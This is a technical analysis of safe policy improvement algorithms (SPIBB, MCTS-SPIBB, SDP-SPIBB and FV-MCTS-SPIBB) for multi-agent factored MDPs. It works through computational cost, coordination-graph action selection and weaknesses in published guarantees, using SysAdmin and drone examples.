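Even when the log is long enough for every component of every factor to pass its threshold, SPIBB must still find the best policy in the constrained set Π0. To do so, it fills in a table with one entry for every pair of joint state and joint action. Counting by factor reduces the amount of data the guarantee requires, but it doesn't reduce the size of the table.

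### The cost of one sweep

To evaluate a policy π in the estimated model, SPIBB can repeat this update for every pair until the values settle:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')$$

A direct implementation of the update uses four nested loops, over states, actions, next states and next actions, so one sweep takes on the order of |S|²|A|² operations. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Single and Multi-Agent Systems* (Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli) gives this figure for SPIBB. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) gives |S|²|A|, which holds if the code computes the inner sum once per next state and reuses it. Solving the equations exactly by inverting a matrix takes on the order of |S|³|A|³ operations.

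The next table applies both figures to multi-agent SysAdmin, on a computer that performs a billion operations per second.

| Machines | Table entries | One sweep, \|S\|²\|A\| | One sweep, \|S\|²\|A\|² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,832 | 0.004 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 4 | 104,976 | 0.7 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 5 | 1.9 million | 2 minutes | 1 hour |
| 8 | 11 billion | 15 years | 3,800 years |

With γ = 0.9, it takes about 22 sweeps to reduce the remaining error by a factor of ten, and SPIBB has to evaluate a new policy after each improvement.

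Bianchi and colleagues found that the original SPIBB code, which inverts a matrix, could not handle even small versions of multi-agent SysAdmin. They rewrote it to use repeated sweeps instead, which worked for 3 machines but not for 4. Based on the table, faster code might handle 4 machines, although the full list of transition probabilities would take up 5.5 gigabytes, and about 890 gigabytes for 5 machines.

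A similar limit appears in the version of SysAdmin that Castellini and colleagues used, where one controller reboots at most one machine per step. Sweeps worked with 12 machines, or 53,248 state-action pairs, and failed with 13, or 114,688 pairs. Both experiments are consistent with a limit between about 53,000 and 105,000 pairs.

Factored SPIBB has the same problem. Simão and Spaan acknowledge that it enumerates the states, first to find the bootstrapped pairs and then to compute the policy. For 8 machines in a ring, the factored transition model has 11,664 numbers (1,296 distributions over nine values), while the table of Q-values has 11 billion entries.

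### Why the value function does not factor

The value function generally can't be stored in the same compact form as the transition model, because it includes all the later steps and influence spreads through the network over time. If the value of a joint state were a sum of terms that each involve only a machine and its neighbours, a planner could avoid the table, and 8 machines would need only a few thousand numbers.

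Suppose a team has three machines in a row, where xᵢ equals 1 if machine i works and 0 if it has failed. Machine 1 never changes state. Machine 2 works at the next step only if machines 1 and 2 both work now, and machine 3 works at the next step only if machines 2 and 3 both work now. The team earns a reward of 1 at each step in which machine 3 works. Each machine's next state depends on at most two variables, and the reward depends only on x₃.

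The reward now is x₃. The reward after one step is x₂x₃. For machine 3 to work after two steps, machines 2 and 3 must both work after one step, which requires all three to work now. The reward after two steps is therefore x₁x₂x₃, and it stays the same from then on:

$$V(x_1,x_2,x_3) = x_3 + \gamma\, x_2x_3 + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\, x_1x_2x_3$$

With γ = 0.9, the last coefficient is 8.1. No sum of functions that each depend on only two machines can reproduce this term. This can be checked by subtracting the total value of the four states with an even number of working machines from the total value of the four states with an odd number. The difference is zero for any sum of functions that each leave out at least one machine, because the terms cancel in pairs. Here it is 11 − 2.9 = 8.1.

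In a ring, a machine's condition after t steps can depend on machines up to t places away. One machine's influence reaches the whole ring in 4 steps with 8 machines and in 16 steps with 32. A reward received 16 steps later still has a weight of 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19. In a star, influence can reach every machine within two steps, regardless of the number of machines.

Koller and Parr (1999), in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs*, made this point about factored models in general. They also argued that the value function is often close to a sum of local terms, because distant influences tend to be weak. That supports approximating it, but the SPIBB theorem requires the exact maximum over Π0. Simão and Spaan decided against factoring another SPIBB variant, which works with values directly, because the value function is "typically not compactly factorized".

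The SPIBB constraint also makes influence spread faster. One machine in a poorly observed situation can force the whole team to copy the baseline, so any agent's action can depend on the condition of a distant machine in the same step.

### How hard the problem is in general

Complexity theory rules out an exact algorithm that avoids the table for every factored MDP, and a simple construction shows why.

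A row of state variables can simulate a computer with a fixed amount of memory. Each variable stores the value of one memory cell, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The state in which the program finishes with the answer "yes" earns a reward. Even with only one action available, deciding whether the starting state has a positive value requires predicting how the program ends, and with K binary cells the program can pass through up to 2ᴷ configurations first.

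Adding choices and chance makes the problem harder. *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) shows that deciding whether a sufficiently successful plan exists is EXPTIME-complete for problems described this compactly. Therefore, no algorithm can solve all such problems in time polynomial in the size of the description, even if P = NP. If the plan may take only polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is still at least as hard as any problem in NP.

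These are worst-case results, and SysAdmin may well be easier. They still apply to SPIBB, because once every pair passes the threshold, Π0 contains all policies and SPIBB has to solve an ordinary factored MDP. More data therefore makes the optimisation harder, whereas with no data Π0 contains only the baseline and no optimisation is needed.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps contribute less than 1% of the maximum return. A planner that needs only an approximately optimal action in the current state can therefore search a limited number of steps ahead and ignore every state that search doesn't reach.

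### Searching from the current state

MCTS-SPIBB, Castellini and colleagues' algorithm, plans this way. It combines SPIBB with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating possible futures and storing the results in a tree. It does not compute a policy in advance. Each time the system reaches a new state, the algorithm runs m simulations from that state, as follows.

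1. In each state that is already in the tree, add up the baseline's probabilities for the bootstrapped actions. With that total probability, draw one of those actions in proportion to its baseline probability.
2. Otherwise, choose the non-bootstrapped action with the highest upper confidence bound (formula below).
3. Draw the next state from the estimated model.
4. On reaching a state that is not in the tree, add it, with an entry for every action. Then continue to the end of the simulation with baseline probabilities for bootstrapped actions and uniformly random choices among the others.
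5. Use the simulated return to update the average value of each action taken inside the tree.

After the last simulation, the algorithm sets the action probabilities in the current state as SPIBB does, with the simulated averages in place of Q. It then draws one action and executes it.

The upper confidence bound in step 2 is

$$\bar Q(s,a) + 2C_p\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where N(s) and N(s, a) count the simulated visits to the state and the action, and C_p controls how much the search explores. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, C_p = 1/√2, and a state has 100 visits. One action has an average of 0.55 after 50 trials, and another has 0.50 after 20 trials. Their bounds are about 0.98 and 1.18, so the search tries the second action next, although its average is lower.

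The simulations have to include bootstrapped actions because the new policy will keep taking them. In the earlier four-action SPIBB example, the two bootstrapped actions have baseline probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, so they appear in about 30% of simulations from that state. The other 70% are used to compare a₂ with a₃. Without the bootstrapped actions, the search would overvalue states where the baseline often takes a harmful action but the log has too little data on that action for the new policy to change its probability.

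Castellini and colleagues prove that the estimated value of the current state converges to its value under the best policy in Π0 as m grows. They conclude that the algorithm's policy converges to SPIBB's and has the same guarantee in the limit.

The tests used gridworlds of up to 5 × 5 and a SysAdmin network of 7 machines, with 20 datasets for each. As the number of simulations rose from 100 to 10,000, the average difference between the two algorithms' returns shrank towards zero. In the SysAdmin test, only 13.4% of actions were above the threshold, so both algorithms had to copy the baseline on most actions, which makes their results more similar.

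The scaling test used the single-controller SysAdmin, in which each machine either works or has failed. The limit was 10 machines for matrix inversion and 12 for repeated sweeps. MCTS-SPIBB still improved on the baseline with 35 machines, or about 34 billion states, taking around 12 seconds per step with 4,000 simulations. In WetChicken, MCTS-SPIBB computed an improved policy for a 70 × 70 grid, while the other algorithms ran out of memory on grids larger than 60 × 60.

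At 12 seconds per state, planning for all 34 billion states would take about 13,000 years. Planning only for the handful of states that a run visits avoids most of this computation. The action space in this test was small, with only 36 options, because the controller reboots at most one of 35 machines.

### Updating only what the log contains

A second algorithm, SDP-SPIBB, keeps the sweeps of policy iteration but skips transitions that never occurred in the log. When the algorithm counts whole states and actions, almost all estimated transition probabilities are zero, and those transitions add nothing to the update's sum over next states. *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDP-SPIBB and reports that both it and MCTS-SPIBB scale much further than SPIBB on four benchmark problems.

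A log with a million transitions contains at most a million different combinations of state, action and next state. For 8 machines, the sums over next states therefore have at most a million non-zero terms in total across all state-action pairs, compared with 4.7 × 10¹⁷ terms in a full sweep. The algorithm still computes values by exact updates, so there is no simulation error.

In their shorter paper on both algorithms, Bianchi and colleagues describe the amount of computation as depending on the dataset, particularly on the state-action pairs above the threshold. Pairs below the threshold should matter too. A pair that occurs once also has a non-zero estimated transition, and the new policy keeps taking that action with the baseline's probability, so the pair's value affects the value of the state. A pair that never occurs has no estimated successors, so the algorithm has to give it a default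 value. As in the example of the two switches and the fuse, this default can change which states look attractive.

Skipping most of the table works only because a flat log is sparse, and counting by factor removes that sparsity. The factored model multiplies local probabilities, so it gives a positive probability to combinations of outcomes that never occurred together. With 8 machines, a single pair can have thousands of possible successors. Once all components pass their thresholds, all 11 billion pairs are non-bootstrapped, including those that never occurred, and the computation per sweep no longer depends on the length of the log. Counting by factor allows far more improvement than the little available when counting whole joint actions, but it replaces a small optimisation problem with one over the full table.

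### What a finite search does to the guarantee

SDP-SPIBB can stop early without much risk. SPIBB starts from the baseline, and exact policy iteration never makes a policy worse in the model it uses (Metelli et al., *Safe Policy Iteration*, 2021). After one complete iteration, the policy therefore performs at least as well as the baseline in the estimated model. Metelli and colleagues add that this can fail when the evaluation or the improvement is only approximate, and the policies may then oscillate.

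MCTS-SPIBB is approximate in this way, but one part of the guarantee holds for any number of simulations. The algorithm always executes bootstrapped actions with exactly their baseline probabilities. The search is random, so a second search in the same state may prefer a different non-bootstrapped action. But if the algorithm builds a new tree with the same number of simulations at every step, then averaged over this randomness it follows a fixed stochastic policy in Π0. The theorem bounds the difference between estimated and true return for every policy in Π0, including this one.

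The gain over the baseline in the estimated model is no longer guaranteed to be positive. Suppose a state has two non-bootstrapped actions, both with plenty of data. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives 1.1 in 99% of cases and -100 in the other 1%, so its average reward is about 0.09. The baseline takes A with probability 0.95, so its average reward is about 0.95.

If the search simulates B 50 times, there is a 60% chance that it never draws the loss, in which case B looks better than A and the search chooses B. Otherwise it chooses A. The resulting policy averages about 0.45, less than half of what the baseline earns. The estimated model is correct and the log has enough data on both actions, so the shortfall comes entirely from the small number of simulations.

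The random continuation in step 4 adds another error. A search with 100 simulations adds at most about 100 states to the tree, so much of each simulated future takes place outside it. There, the algorithm chooses uniformly among the non-bootstrapped actions, even if the baseline chooses well. It therefore underestimates the value of a state that requires carefully chosen actions. Following the baseline for these steps would probably make a short search safer, because the search would then estimate how each action performs if the baseline takes over afterwards.

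To see how errors at single decisions add up, let η be the most that the search policy loses on average at any one decision, compared with the best policy in Π0. Writing π* for that best policy and π_m for the search policy, the gain satisfies

$$\rho(\pi_m, \hat M) - \rho(\pi_0, \hat M) \ \ge\ \rho(\pi^*, \hat M) - \rho(\pi_0, \hat M) - \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, losing 2% of the maximum return at each decision can reduce the total return by up to 20% of that maximum. If the best policy in Π0 would improve on the baseline by 15% of the maximum, the search policy can end up 5% below the baseline in the estimated model. The formula for ζ adds this 5% to the error term.

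An operator would therefore want a bound on η for a given number of simulations. The closest result in the paper by Castellini and colleagues is a bound on the bias of the estimated value of the current state. For a tree of depth D, with L bootstrapped and K non-bootstrapped actions in every state, the bias is

$$O\left(\frac{L^D K D \log m + L^D K^D}{m}\right)$$

With L = K = 2 and D = 20, the term LᴰKᴰ is about 10¹². If the constant hidden in the O notation is close to 1, the bound is vacuous until the search has run about a trillion simulations. The largest search in the experiments used 10,000 simulations.

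Another theorem bounds how far the average simulated return can be from its expected value. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, δ = 0.05, and two equally likely bootstrapped actions together have half of the probability. The bound is then about 0.2 for 10,000 simulations. For 100 simulations it is about 2, which is vacuous because the difference can never exceed 1.

Neither theorem directly bounds the loss from executing the action the search selects. Both also assume that the average return of each action concentrates quickly around its expected value, which is a strong assumption for a tree search because choices deeper in the tree keep changing as the search continues. The proof of the bias bound also replaces the actual share of simulations that take a bootstrapped action with the long-run share, which is exact only in the limit. These results are best read as support for convergence,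 not as a guarantee for a particular m.

The operator can check the complete search policy directly by running it many times in the estimated model, doing the same with the baseline, and keeping the baseline unless the estimated gain is clearly positive. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of an average of independent values in a fixed range. It implies that about 18,000 runs are enough to estimate a policy's return to within 1% of the range of possible returns with 95% confidence. The probability that this check fails must be added to δ.

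However, every step of every run requires a new search. At 12 seconds per search and 15 steps per run, testing the search policy would take about 38 days on one laptop. The runs are independent, so a cluster could finish much sooner. The check certifies the gain only for the number of simulations used in the test, so the operator can't shorten the search afterwards.

### When one state has millions of joint actions

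In multi-agent SysAdmin, both algorithms stop working at 24 machines. Bianchi and colleagues attribute this to the number of joint actions, which is 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) in every joint state.

Castellini and colleagues describe the computation in MCTS-SPIBB as proportional to m, with no direct dependence on the number of states or actions. This is reasonable for a domain with 36 actions, but step 4 creates an entry for every action whenever the algorithm adds a state to the tree. If each entry uses 16 bytes to store a count and an average, one state with 24 machines needs about 270 megabytes, and a tree with 100 states needs 27 gigabytes. With 32 machines, a single state needs 69 gigabytes. SDP-SPIBB probably fails for a related reason, because its update averages over all actions in the next state, and a baseline stored as a table needs a probability for each of them.

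A more efficient implementation could avoid part of this problem. With flat counting, almost all joint actions in a state are bootstrapped, and the algorithm doesn't need to list them. It could store only the joint actions that pass the threshold and sample the others from the baseline, redrawing whenever it gets a stored action. The search would then compare few actions, which would also leave it few chances to improve on the baseline.

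With enough data the shortcut no longer helps, because all 16.8 million joint actions of 24 machines are non-bootstrapped. The confidence bound is infinite for an untried action, so the standard rule tries each action once before it repeats any. At the speed of the 35-machine test, about 330 simulations per second, trying every action once would take 14 hours for a single decision with 24 machines and about five months with 32. When returns are random, one trial also gives a poor estimate of an action's value.

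With 16 machines there are already 65,536 joint actions, more than six times the 10,000 simulations that Bianchi and colleagues allowed MCTS-SPIBB in this comparison. A different exploration rule could skip some actions, but without further knowledge there would be no basis for choosing which. If the value of a joint action can be any number, one of the 16.8 million may be much better than the rest, and a search that tries only half of them will miss it half the time.

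## Choosing a joint action without listing them all

A tree search that keeps a record for every joint action fails at about 24 machines. But in many teams, most agents don't affect each other directly. If the value of a joint action is a sum of small terms, each involving one or two agents, a planner can find the best joint action without checking every one. Bianchi and colleagues use this idea in FV-MCTS-SPIBB (FV stands for "factored value"), their algorithm for large teams.

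### Payoffs on a graph

A coordination graph has a node for each agent and an edge between two agents whose payoffs depend on each other's actions. In a given joint state, the value of a joint action is then

$$Q(\bar a) = \sum_{i} Q_i(a_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} Q_{ij}(a_i, a_j)$$

where the first sum runs over the agents and the second over the edges. For 32 machines in a ring with two local actions each, this takes 32 × 2 individual values and 32 × 4 edge values. Those 192 numbers replace a list of 4.3 billion.

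The formula applies to one joint state at a time, so the payoffs may depend on the whole state in any way. Only the effect of the joint action has to split into terms. This assumption is weaker than requiring the value function to split over the state variables.

### Variable elimination by hand

Take three agents in a row, each with actions 0 and 1. Agent 3 earns 1 by itself for action 0, and the other individual payoffs are zero. The edges have these payoffs:

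| Actions of the pair | Agents 1 and 2 | Agents 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 5 |

Variable elimination removes the agents one at a time and replaces each with a summary of its best responses. Agent 1's best response to agent 2 playing 0 is 0, for a payoff of 4, and its best response to 1 is 1, for 3. Agent 3's best response to 0 is 0, for 2 + 1 = 3, and its best response to 1 is 1, for 5. The total is therefore 4 + 3 = 7 if agent 2 plays 0 and 3 + 5 = 8 if it plays 1. Agent 2 chooses 1, the other two respond with 1, and the team earns 8. Agents 1 and 2 would have chosen (0, 0) if they had considered only the payoff on their shared edge.

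The result is always exact. The amount of computation depends on how many neighbours an agent has when the algorithm removes it, because the summary needs an entry for every combination of those neighbours' actions. Removing an agent also links its neighbours to each other. *Scalable Online Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows this for four agents in a row, where removing agent 2 first creates an edge between agents 1 and 3. The largest number of neighbours any agent has when it is removed is the induced width, and computation grows exponentially with it.

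In a star, the order in which machines are removed greatly affects how many combinations must be compared. Removing an outer machine first requires comparing four combinations, because it has only one neighbour. Removing the hub first in a star of 32 machines requires comparing 4.3 billion. The documentation of the planning software, JuliaHub's *FactoredValueMCTS*, describes an order that starts with the agents with the fewest neighbours, which removes the outer machines first.

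In a ring, removing any agent leaves a smaller ring, so the induced width is 2 for every elimination order and every ring size. Bianchi and colleagues report that variable elimination could not compute actions in a reasonable time for a ring of 16 machines, and they blame the induced width. Their implementation was more likely the cause, since Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs*, ran variable elimination on a ring of 32 in about 35 seconds, with 16,000 simulations per action, 160 times as many as Bianchi and colleagues used.

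Denser graphs are an obstacle. Choudhury and colleagues also simulate delivery drones, which have ten actions each and must coordinate whenever they are close together. With 48 drones, each has 11.8 neighbours on average. Removing a drone with 11 neighbours requires comparing 10¹² combinations of actions.

### Max-Plus message passing

Max-Plus avoids the large summaries. Each agent sends every neighbour a message with one number for each of the neighbour's actions:

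$$m_{i\to j}(y) = \max_{x}\big[\,Q_{ij}(x,y) + Q_i(x) + \textstyle\sum_{k} m_{k\to i}(x)\,\big]$$

x and y are actions of agents i and j, and k runs over i's neighbours other than j. The message value for y is the best payoff available on agent i's side of the edge if agent j plays y. The last term adds the messages i has received from its other neighbours, and it excludes j's message so that j's own payoffs aren't sent back to it. Finally, each agent chooses the action with the highest sum of its individual payoff and its incoming messages.

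In the row of three agents, the messages settle at these values:

| Message | If the receiver plays 0 | If the receiver plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 to agent 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent 3 to agent 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent 2 to agent 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Agent 2 to agent 3 | 6 | 8 |

Agent 2 adds its two messages and gets 7 for action 0 and 8 for action 1. Agent 1 reads the same two totals from its only message, and agent 3 gets them after adding its own payoff of 1 for action 0. All three choose action 1, as before.

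The work in each round is proportional to the number of edges. On a graph without cycles, the messages converge after finitely many rounds and give the best joint action, as long as there are no ties. If the graph has a cycle, an agent's own payoffs can travel around it and return to the agent in later messages, so convergence is not guaranteed.

Three agents connected in a triangle show the problem. Each pair earns 1 if its two actions differ, and agent 1 earns an extra 0.2 for action 1. At most two of the three pairs can differ, so the highest total is 2.2. If all agents update their messages at the same time, starting from zero, they choose (1, 0, 0) after one round, which earns 2.2, but (0, 1, 1) after four rounds, which earns 2. After six rounds the messages again give both actions equal value and the sequence repeats, so the choices never converge, however many rounds are run.

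The star version of SysAdmin has no cycles, but the ring version is a cycle, and the drones' graph can contain many as the drones move. Choudhury and colleagues note that message passing often works well in practice on graphs with cycles. Max-Plus can stop after any round and still return a joint action, while variable elimination must finish first.

### Exploration without joint counts

Factored-value tree search (FV-MCTS) estimates the payoffs by simulation. In each joint state, it keeps an average return and a count for every local action and for every pair of actions on an edge. Max-Plus or variable elimination then picks the joint action from these averages, during the simulations and for the final decision.

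During simulations, an ordinary search adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The bonus depends on how often the search has tried each joint action, which FV-MCTS doesn't record. Two agents might have played (0, 0) and (1, 1) fifty times each. With joint counts, the search would give the untried action (0, 1) an infinite bonus. But each agent has played both of its local actions fifty times, so the individual counts give (0, 1) no priority.

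Choudhury and colleagues therefore treat their bonuses, one per agent and one per edge, as heuristics. An edge bonus would detect the missing pair in this example, but with three or more agents, a combination can remain untried even after all its pairs have occurred. On a cycle, edge bonuses also accumulate with every round of messages, so the algorithm adds them only after the last round. In a test with four machines, the agent bonus was enough when the payoff also included the individual terms Q_i, and adding the edge bonus made little difference.

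FV-MCTS-SPIBB uses the agent bonus, but its printed pseudocode adds the bonus once per neighbour, while the earlier algorithm adds it once per agent. On a ring, this doubles every bonus, which is the same as choosing a larger exploration constant. In a star of 16 machines, the hub's bonus is 15 times as large as it should be, so the search would keep varying the hub's action long after it has settled on actions for the other machines.

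### FV-MCTS-SPIBB step by step

In each state it reaches, whether real or simulated, the algorithm chooses a joint action as follows.

1. Draw a joint action from the baseline.
2. Check the counts of its components. If it is bootstrapped, use it as drawn.
3. Otherwise, discard the draw and run constrained Max-Plus or constrained variable elimination, which are the ordinary methods restricted to well-observed local actions.

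After each simulated step, the algorithm draws the next state from the estimated model and continues. At the end of each simulation, it adds the discounted returns to the averages for the agents and edges. When all simulations are finished, it repeats the same three steps without exploration bonuses and executes the resulting joint action.

The initial draw satisfies the SPIBB constraint. If the bootstrapped joint actions have a total baseline probability of 0.3, the new policy still takes each of them exactly as often as the baseline did, and the other 0.7 goes to whatever the constrained search selects. SPIBB divides the probability in the same way, but it requires a list of the joint actions. FV-MCTS-SPIBB requires only a way to sample from the baseline and a test that can be applied to one joint action at a time.

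### What Theorem 5.1 assumes

Bianchi and colleagues show in Theorem 5.1 that the resulting policy is the best in Π0 for the estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, its performance is then at most ζ below the baseline's, where ζ is the same slack as in the SPIBB theorem.

The theorem requires unlimited simulations, a convergent method for choosing joint actions, a value function with a suitable factorisation, and an exploration bonus that splits into separate parts. The last condition is still an open problem, and Bianchi and colleagues cite their experiments in support of it.

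The theorem assumes that action selection converges to the optimum in Π0 at each level of the tree. Any planner that finds this optimum has SPIBB's guarantee, because the guarantee covers the policy however it was found. Castellini and colleagues proved convergence for a search that keeps separate statistics for every joint action, and that proof doesn't by itself extend to a search in which several joint actions share averages.

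The factorisation condition rarely holds exactly, even for a fixed state. In the earlier example of three machines in a row, the long-run value contains the term 8.1x₁x₂x₃. Suppose each agent decides once whether to repair its machine, which then works at the next step with probability 0.9 if repaired and 0.5 otherwise. If agent 2 repairs, the largest term in the expected value is about 6.56p₁p₃, where p₁ and p₃ are the probabilities that machines 1 and 3 work. A graph that links only adjacent machines has no term for agents 1 and 3 together, so any payoffs on that graph are wrong by at least 0.26 for some joint action. By comparison, the future value is about 6.8 if all three agents repair. An error of this size matters only when two joint actions are almost equally good, but the theorem does not account for it.

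Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, come closest to bounding such errors. Their method, which introduced factored-value search, keeps an average of the whole team's return for every edge. They prove that it eventually picks a joint action within ε of the best if no agent's action changes a neighbouring edge's true payoff by more than a certain limit. For a ring of n agents with two actions each, sampled uniformly, the limit is ε/(2n). A ring has n edges with two agents each, so under this limit changing the joint action can alter the total by at most ε. Every joint action is then within ε of the best, so the theorem doesn't exclude any of them. They also note that they can't extend the result to the exploration rule the search actually uses, because they can't show that the rule chooses actions independently across components.

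### From joint constraints to local ones

Step 3 needs to know which local actions it may use. The printed rule for agent i is

$$\bar B_i(\bar s) = \{a : n(D_k(\bar s,\bar a)) \ge m_k \ \text{ for every factor } k \text{ and every } \bar a \text{ in which agent } i \text{ takes } a\}$$

A local action is permitted only if every joint action that contains it is well observed, so any combination of permitted local actions is well observed. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that Max-Plus finds the best non-bootstrapped joint action, but this also requires every well-observed joint action to consist of permitted local actions, which is not always true.

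In an example not taken from the paper, two agents each have actions 0, 1 and 2, and their joint effect depends on both actions. All nine pairs have enough data except (0, 1) and (1, 0). The rule therefore excludes actions 0 and 1 for both agents and leaves only (2, 2). In the current state, the baseline chooses between (0, 0) and (1, 1) with equal probability and earns 10 either way, while (2, 2) earns 0. The data on pairs the baseline doesn't choose here can come from states that look the same locally but where it acts differently.

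By the definition of a bootstrapped pair, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both well observed. The algorithm discards whichever one it draws and runs the constrained search, which can return only (2, 2). The return falls from 10 to 0, even with a perfect model and unlimited simulations. The new policy is still in Π0, since neither it nor the baseline plays either of the two bootstrapped pairs. But it isn't the best policy in Π0, and the gain in the formula for ζ is −10.

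The paper's prose describes a different test, which counts a joint action as bootstrapped if it contains any excluded local action. Under this test, the algorithm copies (0, 0) and (1, 1) and still earns 10. The policy copies the baseline more often than necessary, so it improves less but remains safe.

The printed rule has a more drastic effect in SysAdmin. Suppose one agent has a single poorly observed action. Every local action of every other agent appears with it in some joint action, so the rule excludes all the other agents' actions and leaves Max-Plus with nothing to choose from. With the test described in the prose, the whole team would copy the baseline.

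The paper's illustration suggests a third version, which decides whether to allow each agent's action using the count for that agent's own factor. In SysAdmin, where each factor depends on one agent's action, this gives exactly the right set of allowed actions. The published improvements on small datasets suggest that the experiments used something like this version, but only the released code can show whether they did. When a factor depends on several agents' actions, as with drones that may collide, counting each agent's action separately allows too many joint actions. The next table applies all three versions to the two-agent example.

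| Version | What the policy can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Printed local rule, joint test by component counts | Always plays (2, 2) | Stays in Π0, return falls from 10 to 0 |
| Printed local rule, joint test from the prose | Copies (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Stays in Π0, return stays at 10 |
| Each agent's action counted separately | May play any of the nine pairs | Can leave Π0 by playing (0, 1) or (1, 0) |

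A simple repair is to put the constraint on the edges by setting the payoff of each under-observed pair to −∞. Variable elimination then searches exactly the well-observed joint actions, provided the graph links all agents whose actions affect the same factor. In the example, it could choose among seven pairs instead of one. The joint action the baseline has just drawn is always permitted, so the search always has at least one option. Max-Plus could still return a forbidden combination on a cyclic graph, so the algorithm would have to check the result and use the drawn action if the result is forbidden.

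### Whose rewards the payoffs count

FV-MCTS-SPIBB uses an update rule from Choudhury and colleagues, which updates each agent's average with that agent's own return and each edge's average with the sum of the returns of the two agents it connects. The sum of all the payoffs therefore counts an agent's return once for the agent and once more for each of its neighbours. According to JuliaHub's documentation, the software follows the paper's formula here.

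On a ring, every return appears three times in the total, but the joint action that maximises the total may not be the best one, because the averages respond differently to different agents' actions. When one agent switches its action, only its own term and the terms for its edges change. These contain its own return three times and each neighbour's return once. The neighbours' individual averages don't depend on this agent's action, so they leave out its effect on the neighbours' returns.

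| Agent that switches | Weight on its own return | Weight on each neighbour's return | Weight on any other agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any machine in a ring | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Outer machine in a star of 16 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hub in a star of 16 | 16 | 1 | none left |

For the team's total return, every weight should be 1.

In Choudhury and colleagues' SysAdmin problem, rebooting a machine makes it good again but loses its current job. Suppose a reboot lowers the machine's own return by 0.5 and raises each of its two neighbours' returns by 0.4, so the team gains 0.3. In a ring, however, the sum of payoffs changes by 3 × (−0.5) + 2 × 0.4 = −0.7, so the search leaves the machine faulty. If the baseline would have rebooted it, the new policy is worse than the baseline in this state.

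The hub of a star is a more extreme case. An action that raises the hub's return by 1 and lowers that of each of 15 outer machines by 0.5 reduces the team's return by 6.5 but increases the sum of payoffs by 8.5. Because a star has no cycles, Max-Plus reliably maximizes this sum instead of the team's return, and more data or simulations would not fix that.

Leaving out the individual terms reduces the weight on an agent's own return by one, but Choudhury and colleagues found that the search performed better with those terms included. Amato and Oliehoek's method handles a switch by a single agent correctly because each edge records the whole team's return. This makes the averages noisier, since each one includes the random outcomes of every machine, and the method still overcounts when several agents switch together. Amato and Oliehoek prove that it recovers the best joint action if no two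 terms share an agent and the search samples each term's actions independently. The first condition fails on any connected graph with more than two agents, because some edges must share an agent.

The harm from the weighting depends on how strongly agents affect each other. In SysAdmin, each agent mostly affects its own machine, so the extra weight on its own return may change few decisions.

### Averages that include copied actions

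Another problem is that the algorithm updates its averages after every simulated joint action, including the bootstrapped ones it copies from the baseline. A copied joint action shares local parts with joint actions that the constrained search is considering, so these updates also affect the estimates for those actions. The updates would be harmless if each joint action had its own average.

For example, suppose agent 1 has two well-observed actions, 0 and 1, and agent 2 has a well-observed action c and a poorly observed action b. The baseline plays (0, b) half the time, for a return of 0, and (0, c) the other half, for a return of 10, so its average return is 5. The alternative (1, c) has a return of 8, and all returns go to agent 1. The best policy in Π0 is the baseline.

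The edge payoffs of 10 for (0, c) and 8 for (1, c) are correct. But half of all simulations play (0, b), and each of them adds a return of 0 to agent 1's average for action 0. That average is therefore at most about 5, while the agent's average for action 1 is 8. The total is then at most about 15 for (0, c) and 16 for (1, c), so the search chooses (1, c), and the policy's average return falls from 5 to 4.

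This error doesn't shrink with more simulations, because the share of copied actions stays the same. An easy remedy is to update the averages for a state only when the constrained search chose the joint action there.

### Which errors the guarantee still covers

The slack formula covers estimation error for any policy in Π0, to the extent that the factored version's proof holds. Most of the approximations only affect which well-observed joint action gets the probability left after copying. The policy therefore stays in Π0, but its gain in the estimated model can be negative.

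| Approximation | Keeps the policy in Π0 | Can make it worse than the baseline in the estimated model |
|---|---|---|
| Too few simulations | yes | yes |
| Max-Plus on a graph with cycles | yes | yes |
| Exploration bonuses for single agents | yes | yes |
| Value that doesn't split over the graph | yes | yes |
| Extra weight on an agent's own return | yes | yes |
| Averages that include copied actions | yes | yes |
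| Printed local rule with the joint test by component counts | yes | yes |
| Printed local rule with the joint test from the prose | yes | no, if the optimisation is exact |
| Counting each agent's action separately when agents interact | no | yes |

Test runs in the estimated model, as for MCTS-SPIBB, can detect a negative gain from any cause in every row where the policy stays in Π0. They don't help with the last row, where the policy is outside Π0 and may take joint actions that have hardly any data. A high return in the estimated model may then come from a few lucky observations of those actions.

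## What the experiments show and what they leave untested

Theorem 5.1 applies to FV-MCTS-SPIBB with unlimited simulations, so the evidence for the version that people can run comes mostly from experiments. Bianchi and colleagues tested it in two simulators, SysAdmin and a drone delivery problem. With plenty of data, it improved on the baseline by a wide margin in both. There is less evidence that it is safe with little data, partly because of how the researchers measured safety.

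### Rings of 4 to 32 machines

In the scaling test, each method controlled a ring of machines for 20 steps, and Bianchi and colleagues averaged the return over 100 runs. FV-MCTS-SPIBB used 100 simulations per decision, a search depth of 20 steps and 8 rounds of Max-Plus messages. MCTS-SPIBB, which keeps separate statistics for every joint action, used 1,000 simulations.

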